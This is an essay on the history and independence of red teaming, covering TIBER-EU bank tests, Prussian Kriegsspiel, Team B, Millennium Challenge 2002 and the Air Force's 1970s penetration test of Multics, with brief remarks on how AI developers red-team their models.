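# Red teaming: its origins in wargames and penetration tests, and whether a developer's own testers can be independent

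## What red teaming is and who takes part

Red teaming means asking people to attack a plan, a building or a computer system so that its owner, buyer or regulator learns where it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which one side played the enemy. Armies, banks, software companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now all use it.

Suppose that a large European bank hires a security firm to break into its network and reach the system that releases payments. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the rules for such tests. The firm attacks the live systems on which customers depend. Inside the bank, only a small control team knows about the test. This team agrees with a public authority on which of the bank's critical functions the attackers may target, and a separate intelligence provider studies who would plausibly attack the bank and how.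 The study yields at least three attack scenarios, including one that would interrupt a service, one that would corrupt data and one that would leak data. Each scenario has "flags", the specific systems or data the attackers try to reach.

The attackers then have at least twelve weeks. They may trick staff with false emails, move from one compromised machine to the next or, with the bank's formal consent, enter a building and plant a device. Unlike criminals, the hired firm cannot ignore the law or spend months preparing, so when it gets stuck the control team may give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and log the fact. Everybody else at the bank works as usual, without knowing about the test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which makes this kind of test a legal duty for the most important financial institutions, explains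 that security staff who knew of a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. Once the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders. The attackers write their report within four weeks, the defenders write down what they noticed and when, and the two sides go through the whole attack step by step.

The security firm in this story is the red team. The blue team is the side that defends, here the staff of the bank and its suppliers. A blue team may know about the test. The glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a blue team that defends under rules a neutral "white team" helps to enforce. NIST also uses "white team" for the few people who know about an unannounced attack in advance, as the control team does at the bank.

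The commissioner orders the test, sets its scope (what the testers may attack, by which means and for how long) and receives the report. At the bank, the test is required by law and several people share the commissioner's role. The control team drafts the scope and hires the firm, and a test manager from the public authority must validate the scope before the test starts. The developer is the organisation that built the system under test. A bank is only partly the developer of its own network because it buys much of its software. A company that tests its own AI model is both developer and commissioner.

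The last people involved are those who read the report. The red team delivers it to the control team, which passes it to the blue team and the test manager, and the bank later writes a summary for the authority. The full report describes working routes into a bank, so the ECB wants access to it strictly controlled, and depositors will not see it.

### The definition and its neighbours

NIST defines a red team as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary" in an attack on an organisation's security. The group's purpose is to improve that security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. This definition is for computer networks, and military staffs use the term more widely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as any team formed to challenge an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions,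 whether or not it plays an enemy. The Ministry calls a team that takes on an adversary's point of view a "red cell", which is closer to what NIST means by a red team.

A red team can be defined as a group authorised to act as an adversary against a plan, organisation or system and to report what it finds. The adversary is worth including in the definition, since Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, call emulating adversaries the defining feature of the practice. The term is often used more loosely in AI. NIST, in its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes it only as a structured effort to find flaws, often in collaboration with the developers.

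Several other practices resemble red teaming, and the penetration test is the hardest to distinguish from it. It is also an authorised attack on a real system, and EU law adds to the confusion by calling the bank test "threat-led penetration testing". NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes assessors, "typically working under specific constraints", who try to get round or defeat a system's security features. The ECB objects that such tests often examine one system in isolation, without simulating an attack on the whole organisation. NIST's *red team exercise* entry, by contrast, makes the organisation's missions and business processes the target, and the NIST security control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises* includes social engineering, the deception of staff, among the methods.

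Red teams have more freedom than penetration testers to choose their methods. A penetration tester told to examine the payments website reports on that website, while a red team told to reach the payments system may ignore the website and telephone the help desk instead. The difference is one of degree, and a penetration test with a wide scope and no warning to staff is effectively a red team test.

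A wargame has a thinking opponent but no attack on a real system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines it as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions shape events and events shape their decisions, usually with an umpire to settle what happens. Peter Perla's 1990 definition, which the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces in its teaching material, excludes the activity of actual forces. The opponent in a wargame defeats a model, so if the umpire's rules are wrong about how long it takes to load a ship, the result will be wrong too. The bank's attackers, by contrast, face its actual passwords and night-shift staff. When the target is a plan that nobody has carried out, there is no real system to break into, and playing the enemy in a wargame may be the best attack available.

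An auditor checks whether an organisation complies with a written standard, but a red team has no such standard to apply. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* describes the outcome as "not a pass or fail", and the attestation that the authority signs at the end certifies that the bank ran the test by the rules. A bank can receive one even if the attackers reached every target. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning by the security researchers Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. That seems right, since an engineer who expects a grade has a motive to keep quiet about known weaknesses.

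Benchmark evaluations, which are common in AI, give a system a fixed set of tasks and count the successes, so anyone can compare two systems on one scale. The ECB, by contrast, expects its red teams to depart from their scenarios when they meet an obstacle and invent another way to the flag. This helps them find holes that nobody had thought to list, but it makes their results hard to express as a number. In one AI exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with little time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. A count of their successes would depend as much on where they chose to test as on how weak the system was.

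Finally, a devil's advocate is someone assigned to dissent. The University at Albany (2019) traces the role to the Catholic Church, which used it to develop objections to making someone a saint. A devil's advocate's audience has to judge whether an objection is sound, whereas a red team that breaks into a bank's payments server and leaves a test file there gives the head of the bank little left to judge. The difference is smaller when the target is a plan, and a writer in the Australian military journal The Forge counts playing devil's advocate as one red teaming technique among others. Even then, a red team in the narrower sense starts from what a particular enemy wants and can do, while a devil's advocate starts from the proposal and opposes it.

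### Three borderline cases

An engineer who spends an afternoon trying to break her own code is not a red team. Nobody has asked her to act as an adversary or is expecting a report, and she may well overlook the same things she overlooked while writing the code. She is practising what the 2021 edition of the British handbook calls a "red team mindset", the habit of using red teaming techniques on one's own everyday problems. That edition moves towards this mindset and away from formal teams, which take time to set up, though the Ministry still advises that a separate team should carry out the longer and more formal exercises. If the engineer's manager asks a colleague from another group to attack the code and report back, that meets the definition, even though both engineers work for the same company.

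A stranger who finds a flaw in a company's product and reports it doesn't meet the definition either, however good the finding, because nobody authorised the attack. The bank's testers work under a contract, and the EU rules forbid them to include systems outside the agreed scope or disclose results without permission. A stranger has not agreed to such limits and can look anywhere and tell anyone, at some legal risk. Sinha and colleagues want AI developers to adopt computer security's customs for this situation, including coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder and the company agree on how and when a flaw becomes public. A company can also publish a "bug bounty", a standing offer to pay for reported flaws, which authorises attacks made within its terms.

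Automated attack programs are the hardest of these cases to classify, because the definition refers to a group and a program is not one. A scanner that runs through a list of known faults is clearly a tool. Under the control reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, another NIST control, even penetration testing goes beyond automated scanning and requires testers with demonstrable skill. A language model that composes an attack, reads the reply and tries something else differs from a scanner because it adapts, as a human opponent would. Feffer and colleagues accept such models as one of three kinds of AI red team, alongside hand-picked experts and crowds of recruited testers. They also note a limitation in the work they surveyed, where a second program decided which replies counted as offensive but had been trained on existing collections of examples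 that covered only some kinds of offence. Whoever chooses the judging program therefore partly determines the result. It makes most sense to treat the attack program as equipment and ask who runs it, who decides what counts as a success and who reads the output. If the developer does all of these, the program is part of an in-house test, however inventive its attacks.

### Whom the tester works for

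An in-house tester is an employee of the developer or the organisation under test. The ECB permits such testers only as an exception and with the test manager's prior approval. It acknowledges that they know the bank well, but sees a drawback in this because they know in advance what the bank's alarms can detect and may have grown used to its systems and people. EU law requires a bank that uses its own staff to bring in outsiders for every third test, and a team that mixes the two counts as in-house. The *DORA* page of the FMA, Austria's financial regulator, explains that the largest banks may not use their own staff at all.

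An outside tester works for an organisation other than the developer, whether or not the developer pays for the work or grants access. Many are paid by the developer, including the security firm at the bank. The bank selects the firm and signs the contract, although a public authority oversees the procedure, approves the plan and can refuse to recognise a test if it finds misconduct.

Other outside testers come from a buyer, a regulator or another arm of government. In 2022, according to the American broadcaster WTOP, a team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) moved through the network of a large operator of critical infrastructure. A login that required a second proof of identity kept the team out of one key system, but the operator never detected the team, even when the testers deliberately tried to set off a response. The testers worked for the government,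 so their income did not depend on the operator hiring them again.

The last group is outsiders who test a system uninvited and report the results. They are not a red team, but they belong in the comparison because they sometimes find problems that the authorised testers missed or were told to leave alone.

Employment and payment are only some of the ties that can compromise a tester's independence, and they matter less for some results than for others. If a red team shows the bank a way into the payments system, the bank can try the route itself and close it, regardless of who paid the testers. But a clean report, one that lists no serious flaws, gives an outsider nothing to try. How much can a developer learn about its own system from testers it employs, pays or gives access to, and how much can everyone else learn from their report, especially a clean one?

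## The opponent in wargames, from Kriegsspiel to the Cold War red team

The Prussian army was the first to adopt a wargame as a serious tool for training officers. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz had an early version by 1812, and his son, a lieutenant, developed it into the version that spread. The game's name, Kriegsspiel, is German for "wargame". According to *Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?*, an article in the British Journal for Military History, Prussian regiments received the rules and sets of equipment in the summer of 1824. One purpose was to give officers practice in handling troop formations.

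### How the Prussian game worked

Two teams of officers sat in separate rooms. An umpire, usually a senior officer, described the general situation to both, then told each team what forces it had, where they stood and what it had to achieve. Each team had its own map, with small lead blocks marking its own troops and any enemy troops it had discovered, so most enemy positions stayed hidden. *The Prussian "Kriegsspiel"* (2019), a page by researchers who replay the game with reconstructed equipment, says that players do not need to know the rules. They write orders to imaginary subordinates and receive written replies that imitate reports from the field.

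Suppose one commander orders a battalion to occupy a wood two kilometres away. The umpire works out how far the men can march in the time available, and he may delay the order for as long as a rider would need to deliver it. If the other side has hidden guns behind the wood, the umpire rolls a die, reads the losses from a printed table and writes a message that the battalion's officer might send, such as "Under fire from the right, enemy strength unknown." The commander must decide what to do based on that message, while his opponent in the next room reads a different one. After the game, everyone discusses the decisions.

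An officer who writes a battle plan also decides what the enemy will do, and he tends to choose what the plan requires. In Kriegsspiel, another officer played the enemy and tried to win. He might attack an hour earlier than the plan assumed, or go around a wood the plan expected him to occupy. An umpire decided what happened when the two sides met, so neither could assume that its own attack had worked.

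The tables restrained the umpire, but they made the game slow and hard to run. According to the International Kriegsspiel Society, a group of present-day players, two officers attacked these "rigid" rules in the 1870s. Jakob Meckel argued that many of them kept people from using the game. Verdy du Vernois went further in 1876 and proposed that the umpire simply judge the result of each fight, with an ordinary die or with none. This "free" Kriegsspiel is faster, and a good umpire can allow for things that no table covers. But the result then depends on the umpire's fairness, and in an army the umpire may be junior to somebody who wants a particular answer.

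The Japanese navy ran into this problem in May 1942, during a four-day game of its planned attack on the American base at Midway. The Defense Science Board (2003), in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, recounts that Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when they ruled against the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would react if American carriers appeared on its flank, the vague answer suggested that no plan existed. Many officers thought the plan underestimated the enemy but did not say so. The following month American carriers did appear on the flank, and Japan lost four of its own. The Board, which advises the US defence secretary, relies on a book that two Japanese officers published after the war, when it was easier to see which question had mattered. If their account is right, the game exposed the flaw in the plan and Ugaki disregarded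 it.

The Board also cites a successful case, a series of games played by the US Naval War College between 1923 and 1935. The games suggested that aircraft carriers could fight independently, at a time when naval doctrine treated them as support for battleships. The Board says the games affected which ships the navy bought.

### Where the "red" comes from

Many accounts trace the name "red team" to the Prussian blocks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, and that these colours established the idea of a red team. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says instead that the US military coined the term, and that the colour came from the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. Both papers are about AI and repeat earlier writers. The first also dates the Prussian army's adoption of the game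 to 1812, twelve years before the regiments received their sets.

US war plans of the 1920s and 1930s used colours for countries. The United States was Blue, Japan was Orange and Britain was Red. By 1945, American planners had therefore long used blue for their own side, but red did not yet mean the enemy in general. This makes an unbroken tradition from the Prussian blocks to the Pentagon less likely, though it does not rule one out.

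The phrase "red team" seems to be newer than the use of red and blue for the sides in a wargame. The best-known history of red teaming is *Red Team* (2015) by Micah Zenko, then a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. Drawing on Zenko and the computer scientist Hussein Abbass, Feffer and colleagues report that the US military formally used the term as early as the 1960s for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. The Strategy Bridge's *Advocatus Diaboli*, a review of Zenko's book, also places the term in Cold War games.

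The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, helped establish the practice. In the 1950s its staff played political games in which specialists acted for foreign governments and referees ruled on which moves were possible. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States in RAND's Cold War military simulations. Accounts of the early 1960s also mention a red team and a blue team that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, assembled to consider which company should build a new military aircraft. If those accounts are right, people were already using the terms loosely for two sides of an argument.

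There is good evidence that "red team" is an American phrase, in use by the 1960s, and that red usually meant the Soviet Union at first. Nobody has shown who used the phrase first, or whether the people who chose the colour were thinking of the Soviet flag, older wargames or both. A note from one of the games' designers might settle the matter, but none of these accounts quotes one.

In practice, the red side often didn't fight like the enemy. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), a short commentary on a military affairs website, complains that the officers assigned to play the enemy in Pentagon games usually ran it much like an American force with worse equipment. A few fought as the enemy would. Their superiors disliked this because the results were unpredictable, although unpredictability is the main reason to have a live opponent.

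### Teams that challenge plans and estimates

Like the British handbook, Zenko uses "red teaming" in a wide sense that includes "alternative analysis", in which a second group studies a question and may reach a different answer. A reviewer for NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, warns readers that this sense is not the most common one. Intelligence agencies, which tend to make mistakes of interpretation, did much to shape it. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, US agencies tried to set up a programme of devil's advocates. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article on the CIA's website, describes this effort as largely unknown.

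A much more famous attempt followed in 1976, when the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts see the secret evidence and write competing estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Critics thought the agency's yearly estimates understated the threat. The agency's analysts were Team A. Three outside panels worked on different subjects, and the name Team B stuck to the one on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. His panel accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as American ones would, and concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority rather than a balance.

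People have argued about the quality of this work ever since. The panel's members already held hard-line views when they were invited, and a US Senate committee reviewing the episode in 1978 objected that they represented only one part of the range of opinion. Some of their projections were badly wrong. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. They also found no evidence of a new Soviet way to detect submarines without sound, but argued that the Soviets might have one anyway. Pipes maintained that the panel had forced the agency to take Soviet doctrine and intentions seriously, a fair point about method even if the forecasts were poor. The panel's conclusions reached the press before the end of 1976, and the exercise became part of a public campaign against détente.

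Team B was independent of the CIA in that its members did not work there, but whoever chooses a team's members can largely choose its conclusions. In Kriegsspiel, an umpire could rule that an attack had failed, but there is no quick way to find out who is right about an intelligence estimate.

The Defense Science Board's 2003 report used both meanings of the term. It counted teams as red teams if they played the enemy, acted as devil's advocate or gave independent advice, provided an organisation set them up to challenge its own plans or assumptions. The Board called the Pentagon's record with such teams "mixed at best", and much of the report is about why they fail.

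Some red teams do not take the job seriously, and the Board's own members said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams. Others lose their independence, either because the organisation has "captured" them or because they try to work out what the sponsor really wants and supply it. A team can also keep so far away from decision makers or the blue team that everybody treats it as one more outside critic. If it leaks its findings, decision makers stop trusting it. Teams that play an enemy may also fail because they imagine an enemy who thinks as they do, or because they are too weak to give the blue side any trouble.

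Guarding against one of these failures can make another more likely. A team that works closely with the blue side learns how the system really works, but it may come to share the blue side's assumptions. The Board describes the main task as managing this trade-off between independence and interaction. It also wants the team to have "top cover", a senior patron who protects it and makes sure somebody considers its results.

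Two of the Board's cases show why it considered the patron so important. Since the early 1970s a US Navy programme had been looking for ways an enemy might find or threaten the navy's missile submarines. Its staff had detailed access to the submarine programme, stable funding and freedom to criticise, and they answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order changes. The Board considered it a success. A missile defence project in New Mexico asked small groups of young officers and civilians, most with recent engineering degrees, to defeat American missile defences without access to secret information. They built devices from commercial parts, and some of the devices worked in real flight tests, but the Board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result.

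The Board also recommended that military colleges teach red teaming and study how to do it better. In the mid-2000s the US Army set up a red teaming school at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, rather misleadingly called the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. The Council on Foreign Relations' teaching notes to Zenko's book recommend several exercises from the school's handbook. In one, called "Five Will Get You Twenty-Five", people write their ideas on unsigned cards, pass them round and score each card five times, from one to five. A captain's idea can then outscore a general's without the captain having to contradict anyone. The exercise addresses a problem the Board had also noticed, that junior people are uneasy about disagreeing with senior ones in any group larger than two.

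In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, published a doctrine note on using red teams to criticise operations during planning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* summarises the note. In 2021 the Army closed the Leavenworth school. The Board had doubted from the start that new institutions would achieve much unless the department's culture changed.

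### Millennium Challenge 2002

The Board's report came out a year after Millennium Challenge, the most notorious red team exercise the US military has held. Congress had ordered a large experiment in new ways of fighting, and US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that has since closed, spent more than two years preparing it. The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. Troops carried out real landings and parachute operations at sites across the United States, while other forces existed only in a simulation that linked 42 computer models.

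According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise's main purpose was to assess a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. The idea was roughly that American forces with much better information than the enemy would strike what mattered most to him and finish the war quickly. The command also wanted to test new headquarters arrangements, a database that treated the enemy's society as one connected system, and dozens of smaller ideas.

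The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007. The blue team was an American task force. The red team, which the military calls an opposing force, belonged to a renegade commander who controlled the south of his country and some disputed islands. Paul Van Riper, a retired US Marine lieutenant general, played this commander. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had brought him in and later told reporters that he had done so because Van Riper was controversial. A control group that answered to Kernan's command ran the exercise and ruled on what happened in it.

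Van Riper described what happened next in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Blue presented a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July and ignored his offers to negotiate, so he concluded that an attack was coming and decided to strike first. Knowing that Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls, he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights. On 26 July he rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue did not react. As more American amphibious ships came through the straits the next morning, he decided to send ships, aircraft and missiles against the fleet together. The attack defeated the American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified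 documents.

Van Riper used small boats, fishing vessels and captured freighters, but he wrote in his report that they "had minimal effects", although the story has since become one about a low-tech enemy with motorboats. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) likewise reported at the time that he had beaten Blue's futuristic forces with conventional ones. The main surprises were when he attacked and how little of his preparation Blue's expensive listening equipment had picked up.

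A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience reviewed the simulation's results and concluded that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The control group ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had reached its figure by asking how many ships Blue needed to carry on.

Wargame organizers can fairly record that a fleet sank and then refloat it to study something else. Kernan agreed when a reporter suggested that this happens in wargames, and he seems to have had little choice, with thousands of troops waiting for their part to begin. It becomes a problem if the people assessing the concept use the second result and forget the first.

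Kernan also had reasons to doubt the sinking itself. At a press conference that September, transcribed in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he explained that the real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes close to the American coast. The computer copied their positions, so the simulated fleet sat just off the enemy's shore, where the navy would never have put it. The organisers had switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept firing at civilian aircraft and shipping.

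In his report, Van Riper partly answers the point about defences. Blue's simulated missiles turned out to be unable to shoot down air-launched missiles, so the naval officer removed every hit by air-launched missiles from his count. This saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. His correction did not address surface-launched missiles or the fleet's position. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how many ships a real enemy would sink, but better evidence that Blue had failed to notice preparations for an attack.

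The control group had restricted Red before the attack and restricted it much more afterwards. The scenario had skipped seventeen days, during which Blue's forces sailed into the Gulf and Red could not lay mines or attack. Red could not start major operations at night, and under a rule of 29 July Blue's ground troops could attack at night while Red's could only defend themselves. Blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007 even if deliveries had come a year early.

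Also on 29 July, the exercise director began sending instructions to Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Some were orders to switch on Red's air defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If that did not clear a path for Blue's aircraft, the controllers would turn the remaining defences off. The director refused to let Red use chemical weapons, although they were central to Red's strategy. On 5 August the control group had Red's troops surrender on two of the four disputed islands, because Blue had too few forces to attack all four. Blue could not find Van Riper's character, so the controllers wrote his location into the script each day until Blue killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

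Van Riper gave up his role in protest. According to the Taipei Times (2002), he told the *Army Times* that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted" to produce an American win, and he warned that the Pentagon might wrongly conclude that its new tactics worked. General Peter Pace, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, replied that he did not believe anyone had rigged the exercise. Zenko (2015) later took Van Riper's side, describing it in the subtitle of *Millennium Challenge* as "a corrupted military exercise".

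Van Riper's complaint deserves to be taken seriously partly because he graded how much each restriction affected the assessment, and rated several as minor. But he could see only his own side. For instance, he complained that Blue had made almost no use of propaganda, and control staff later told him that Blue had produced a good deal of it, which for some reason never reached him.

Kernan replied that Van Riper had judged an experiment as though it were an exercise. The organisers had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the armed forces needed them for operations elsewhere. If Red had contaminated the landing zone with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed somewhere else, but Kernan's troops could do neither. The troops also had training to complete, and the command wanted to see whether a headquarters could plan a raid at short notice, so a raid had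 to take place whether or not the game had led to one. Kernan also suspected that Van Riper had worked out when the organisers would have to do certain things. If he had, he was exploiting the timetable of the exercise and may not have found any weakness in the plan.

These reasons for the controllers' intervention are mostly persuasive, but they don't make the later results good evidence about Rapid Decisive Operations. Troops can still practise a parachute landing after someone has switched off the enemy's air defences, but the landing can't show whether the concept would have got them past those defences. The Defense Science Board concluded that Millennium Challenge was "more demonstration than experiment" and that its organisers had precluded free play. Kernan denied having preconceived anything, and he did recommend only two of the four main concepts, holding back two that his own side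 favoured. He thought that those two, the enemy database and "effects-based operations" (the use of every kind of national power to influence an enemy), needed more work. Van Riper had been unable to see the benefits of either.

Van Riper had spent his career in the forces whose ideas he was testing, and he owed his place in the exercise to the general in charge, but neither fact made him hold back. His attack was informative because he could choose his moves and the simulation, though flawed, determined their results. Once the control group took over choosing Red's moves and deciding their results, a more independent opponent would have made no difference.

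The command also had a say in who could read his report. When reporters asked for it at the press conference, Kernan said much of it could probably be released in time, but he had to brief the defence secretary first. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive requested the report in 2013. Five agencies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released part in 2024, twenty-two years after the exercise.

Whoever commissions a test has less room to overrule the result when the attack is on a real system. At the end of the Second World War the British captured a German air defence command in Denmark intact, and in June and July 1945 they flew full-scale mock raids against it to find out how well their radar jamming had worked. The test was partly artificial, since no German fighters took off and most of the operators were inexperienced. But no umpire had to decide whether the operators could see the bombers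 on their screens.

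## Tiger teams and the penetration test

An attack on a computer doesn't need an umpire either, because a tester who reads a file the system should have protected can print it as proof. Government agencies began ordering such attacks in the 1960s, when people first shared a computer and had to rely on it to keep their work separate.

### Many users on one machine

Before time-sharing, most computers worked in batches. Users handed in programs on punched cards, the machine ran them one after another, and the users came back hours later for the printed results. The owner could protect secret work by locking the room and clearing the machine between jobs. Time-sharing let people at separate terminals use the same computer at once, with the machine switching between them so quickly that each seemed to have it to themselves. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997)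 describes a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could serve 24 people by 1963. Users' programs and data sat in the same memory, and only the operating system, the software that shares out a machine's resources, kept one user away from another's files.

One Friday afternoon in 1965, two people at MIT edited files in the same directory, and the editing program mixed up their temporary copies. After that, everyone who logged in saw the whole password file as the message of the day, until a user froze the machine, as Van Vleck, one of the programmers, recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*.

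A university could tolerate such accidents, but a military computer might hold top secret files while some of its users had no clearance. The armed services could buy separate machines for secret work or clear every user to the highest level, but both options were expensive. Then a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a computer that it also used for a classified aircraft project, and the Pentagon found that it had no policy on such sharing.

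The problem became public at the Spring Joint Computer Conference of 1967, where Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation opened a special session on it. He and his colleagues had already been discussing it for some time, and RAND had tried to bypass the controls of early time-sharing systems for the government. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which rarely sent out speakers, told the audience that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". Manufacturers had mostly guarded against one program accidentally overwriting another, but Peters also wanted to stop programs from deliberately reading data they were not authorized to read.

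Peters wanted the system's designers to keep the most powerful part of the operating system very small, so that they could show a responsible authority that it worked correctly for every possible input. He did not propose testing the system by attacking it. He thought his approach would add perhaps ten per cent to the cost of the software, an estimate that turned out to be too low.

That October the Pentagon set up a task force under Ware, with members from the NSA, the CIA, universities and contractors. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect secrets on a shared computer only if every user had clearance and worked at a guarded terminal.

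The Ware report, as it came to be known, required that certifying a system for secret work include a deliberate attempt to penetrate it. The task force had noticed that users of even the best designs found ways to chain actions together that the designers had not foreseen. The attackers should be technically competent and should neither belong nor answer to the design group or the agency operating the computer. For sensitive systems, some attempts should come without warning. The task force also asked the Pentagon to appoint a "technical agent" to certify systems, and warned that it would be hard to create one quickly.

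Few people could act on this advice, because the Pentagon classified the report. According to its cover, everything in it could be found in a well-stocked technical library, but the involvement of officials in writing it might make it look authoritative. Ware (2000) noted in *Historical Document Up on RAND Site* that it stayed classified for nine years.

Roger Schell, a US Air Force major, thought Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions. In 1972 he commissioned a second study from a panel that included James Anderson, a consultant who had served on Ware's technical panel. The resulting report, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, estimated that keeping secret work separate from other work cost the Air Force alone about an extra $100 million a year.

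The panel had little faith in "tiger teams", then the name for groups assigned to break into a computer system to test its security. It recommended spending $8 million on designing systems that could be shown to be secure. Schell's own office was already attacking a computer system by then, partly to win support for designing such systems.

### The Air Force attacks Multics

The system was Multics, a time-sharing operating system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell. Its designers had made security a goal from the start, and it was probably the most secure commercial system available. The Air Force Data Services Center in the Pentagon wanted a single computer for users at every level from unclassified to top secret. In February 1972 the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, where Schell worked, picked Multics as a candidate for this.

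*Thirty Years Later* (2002), by Karger and Schell, reports that the Air Force proposed a research project to improve the security of Multics, but Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. The Air Force then commissioned the attack to show that Multics was not secure enough. The Air Force was a prospective user of the system, and Honeywell, the developer, neither ordered the test nor set its scope.

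The testers therefore had no reason to please Honeywell, but they did have a reason to find flaws. Schell already believed that operating systems needed a fundamental redesign, and a successful attack would support that view. Honeywell could check each flaw for itself, so this motive matters mainly for the testers' overall judgement of how bad the flaws were. That judgement was rather favourable to Multics.

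Paul Karger, a second lieutenant, carried out the analysis with Schell. Both had worked on Multics at MIT, Karger as an undergraduate and Schell as a doctoral student, and both had left months before anyone considered the test. They say they used no privileged accounts on the MIT and Honeywell computers they attacked, contrary to a later rumor that they succeeded only because they had privileged access. The Air Force bought time on both machines, as any customer could, under contracts that allowed security testing. Every user at MIT could read the Multics source code.

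The testers used privileged accounts on the Air Force's own Multics computers. They practiced on one of these, at the Rome Air Development Center, which was realistic because a foreign intelligence service could also have obtained a duplicate to practice on. The testers did not work for the developers but knew the system almost as well as the developers did, which must have helped them.

They had less than half of one person's working time for the project. They aimed to find one weakness in each of three areas: hardware, software and procedures. They tried to work as a spy would, taking or changing sensitive data without the staff noticing, but to do no real harm. They kept their attack programs encrypted and locked the paperwork in a safe approved for top secret documents. When one early attempt crashed the computer, the maintenance staff, who did not know about the attacks, blamed a disk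 error.

To check the hardware, the testers wrote a program that tested the computer's protective circuits once a minute, and ran it for 1,100 hours over a year. No component failed, but the program revealed a design error that in rare circumstances made the processor skip checking whether a user was allowed to access a piece of data. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a change engineers had made to MIT's machine and then to all the others.

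The testers were looking for one software flaw and found three. The first was that a privileged part of the system did not fully check the information that an ordinary program passed to it. The second arose when the designers moved a privileged routine out of the protected core to make it faster, which exposed it to hostile programs it was not designed to resist. The third was in code that relied on a safeguard the designers had since removed. The developers had started looking for such code but never finished.

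The procedural controls covered things like passwords and changes to the system's software. The testers planted code in the software libraries and altered the records that would have shown when the files had changed. They also copied the password file, which Van Vleck's program had encrypted with a weak method. Van Vleck remembers a meeting where they handed him his password on a slip of paper.

The most ambitious part of the exercise involved "trap doors", pieces of code hidden in a system to let somebody past its controls. Karger and Schell wanted to know whether a developer would notice one and whether it would reach customers. They put a trap door into the MIT computer that programmers used to prepare the next version of Multics. Honeywell then unknowingly delivered the trap door to the Pentagon. The testers had disarmed it, so it could do no damage unless someone changed one instruction.

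Karger and Schell hinted at this trap door in their report of June 1974, but nobody found it for about another year. It was discovered after an intensive security audit at General Motors, which also used Multics, turned up an odd error message. Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in that model of the computer, but Karger and Schell are more convincing, since they planted it and can name where it was found. They also write that they left no trap doors behind when the analysis ended, which is hard to reconcile with the discovery at General Motors unless they meant working trap doors.

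This part of the test examined Honeywell's quality control and deliveries as well as its software. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply the source code, so that the Air Force could rebuild the system and avoid anything added later. Karger and Schell pointed out that somebody could hide a trap door in the compiler, the program that does the rebuilding. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, later built such a compiler and described it in a 1984 lecture.

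The 1974 report *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* concluded that Multics was significantly better than other systems of its day but that nobody could certify it as secure. It found that the Pentagon could use Multics if every user held at least a secret clearance, and that a system fit for uncleared users could be built on its design. The Air Force withheld the report until the developers had repaired the flaws it described. Honeywell agreed to strengthen Multics after all. A more thorough redesign also began, but the Air Force stopped funding it in August 1976.

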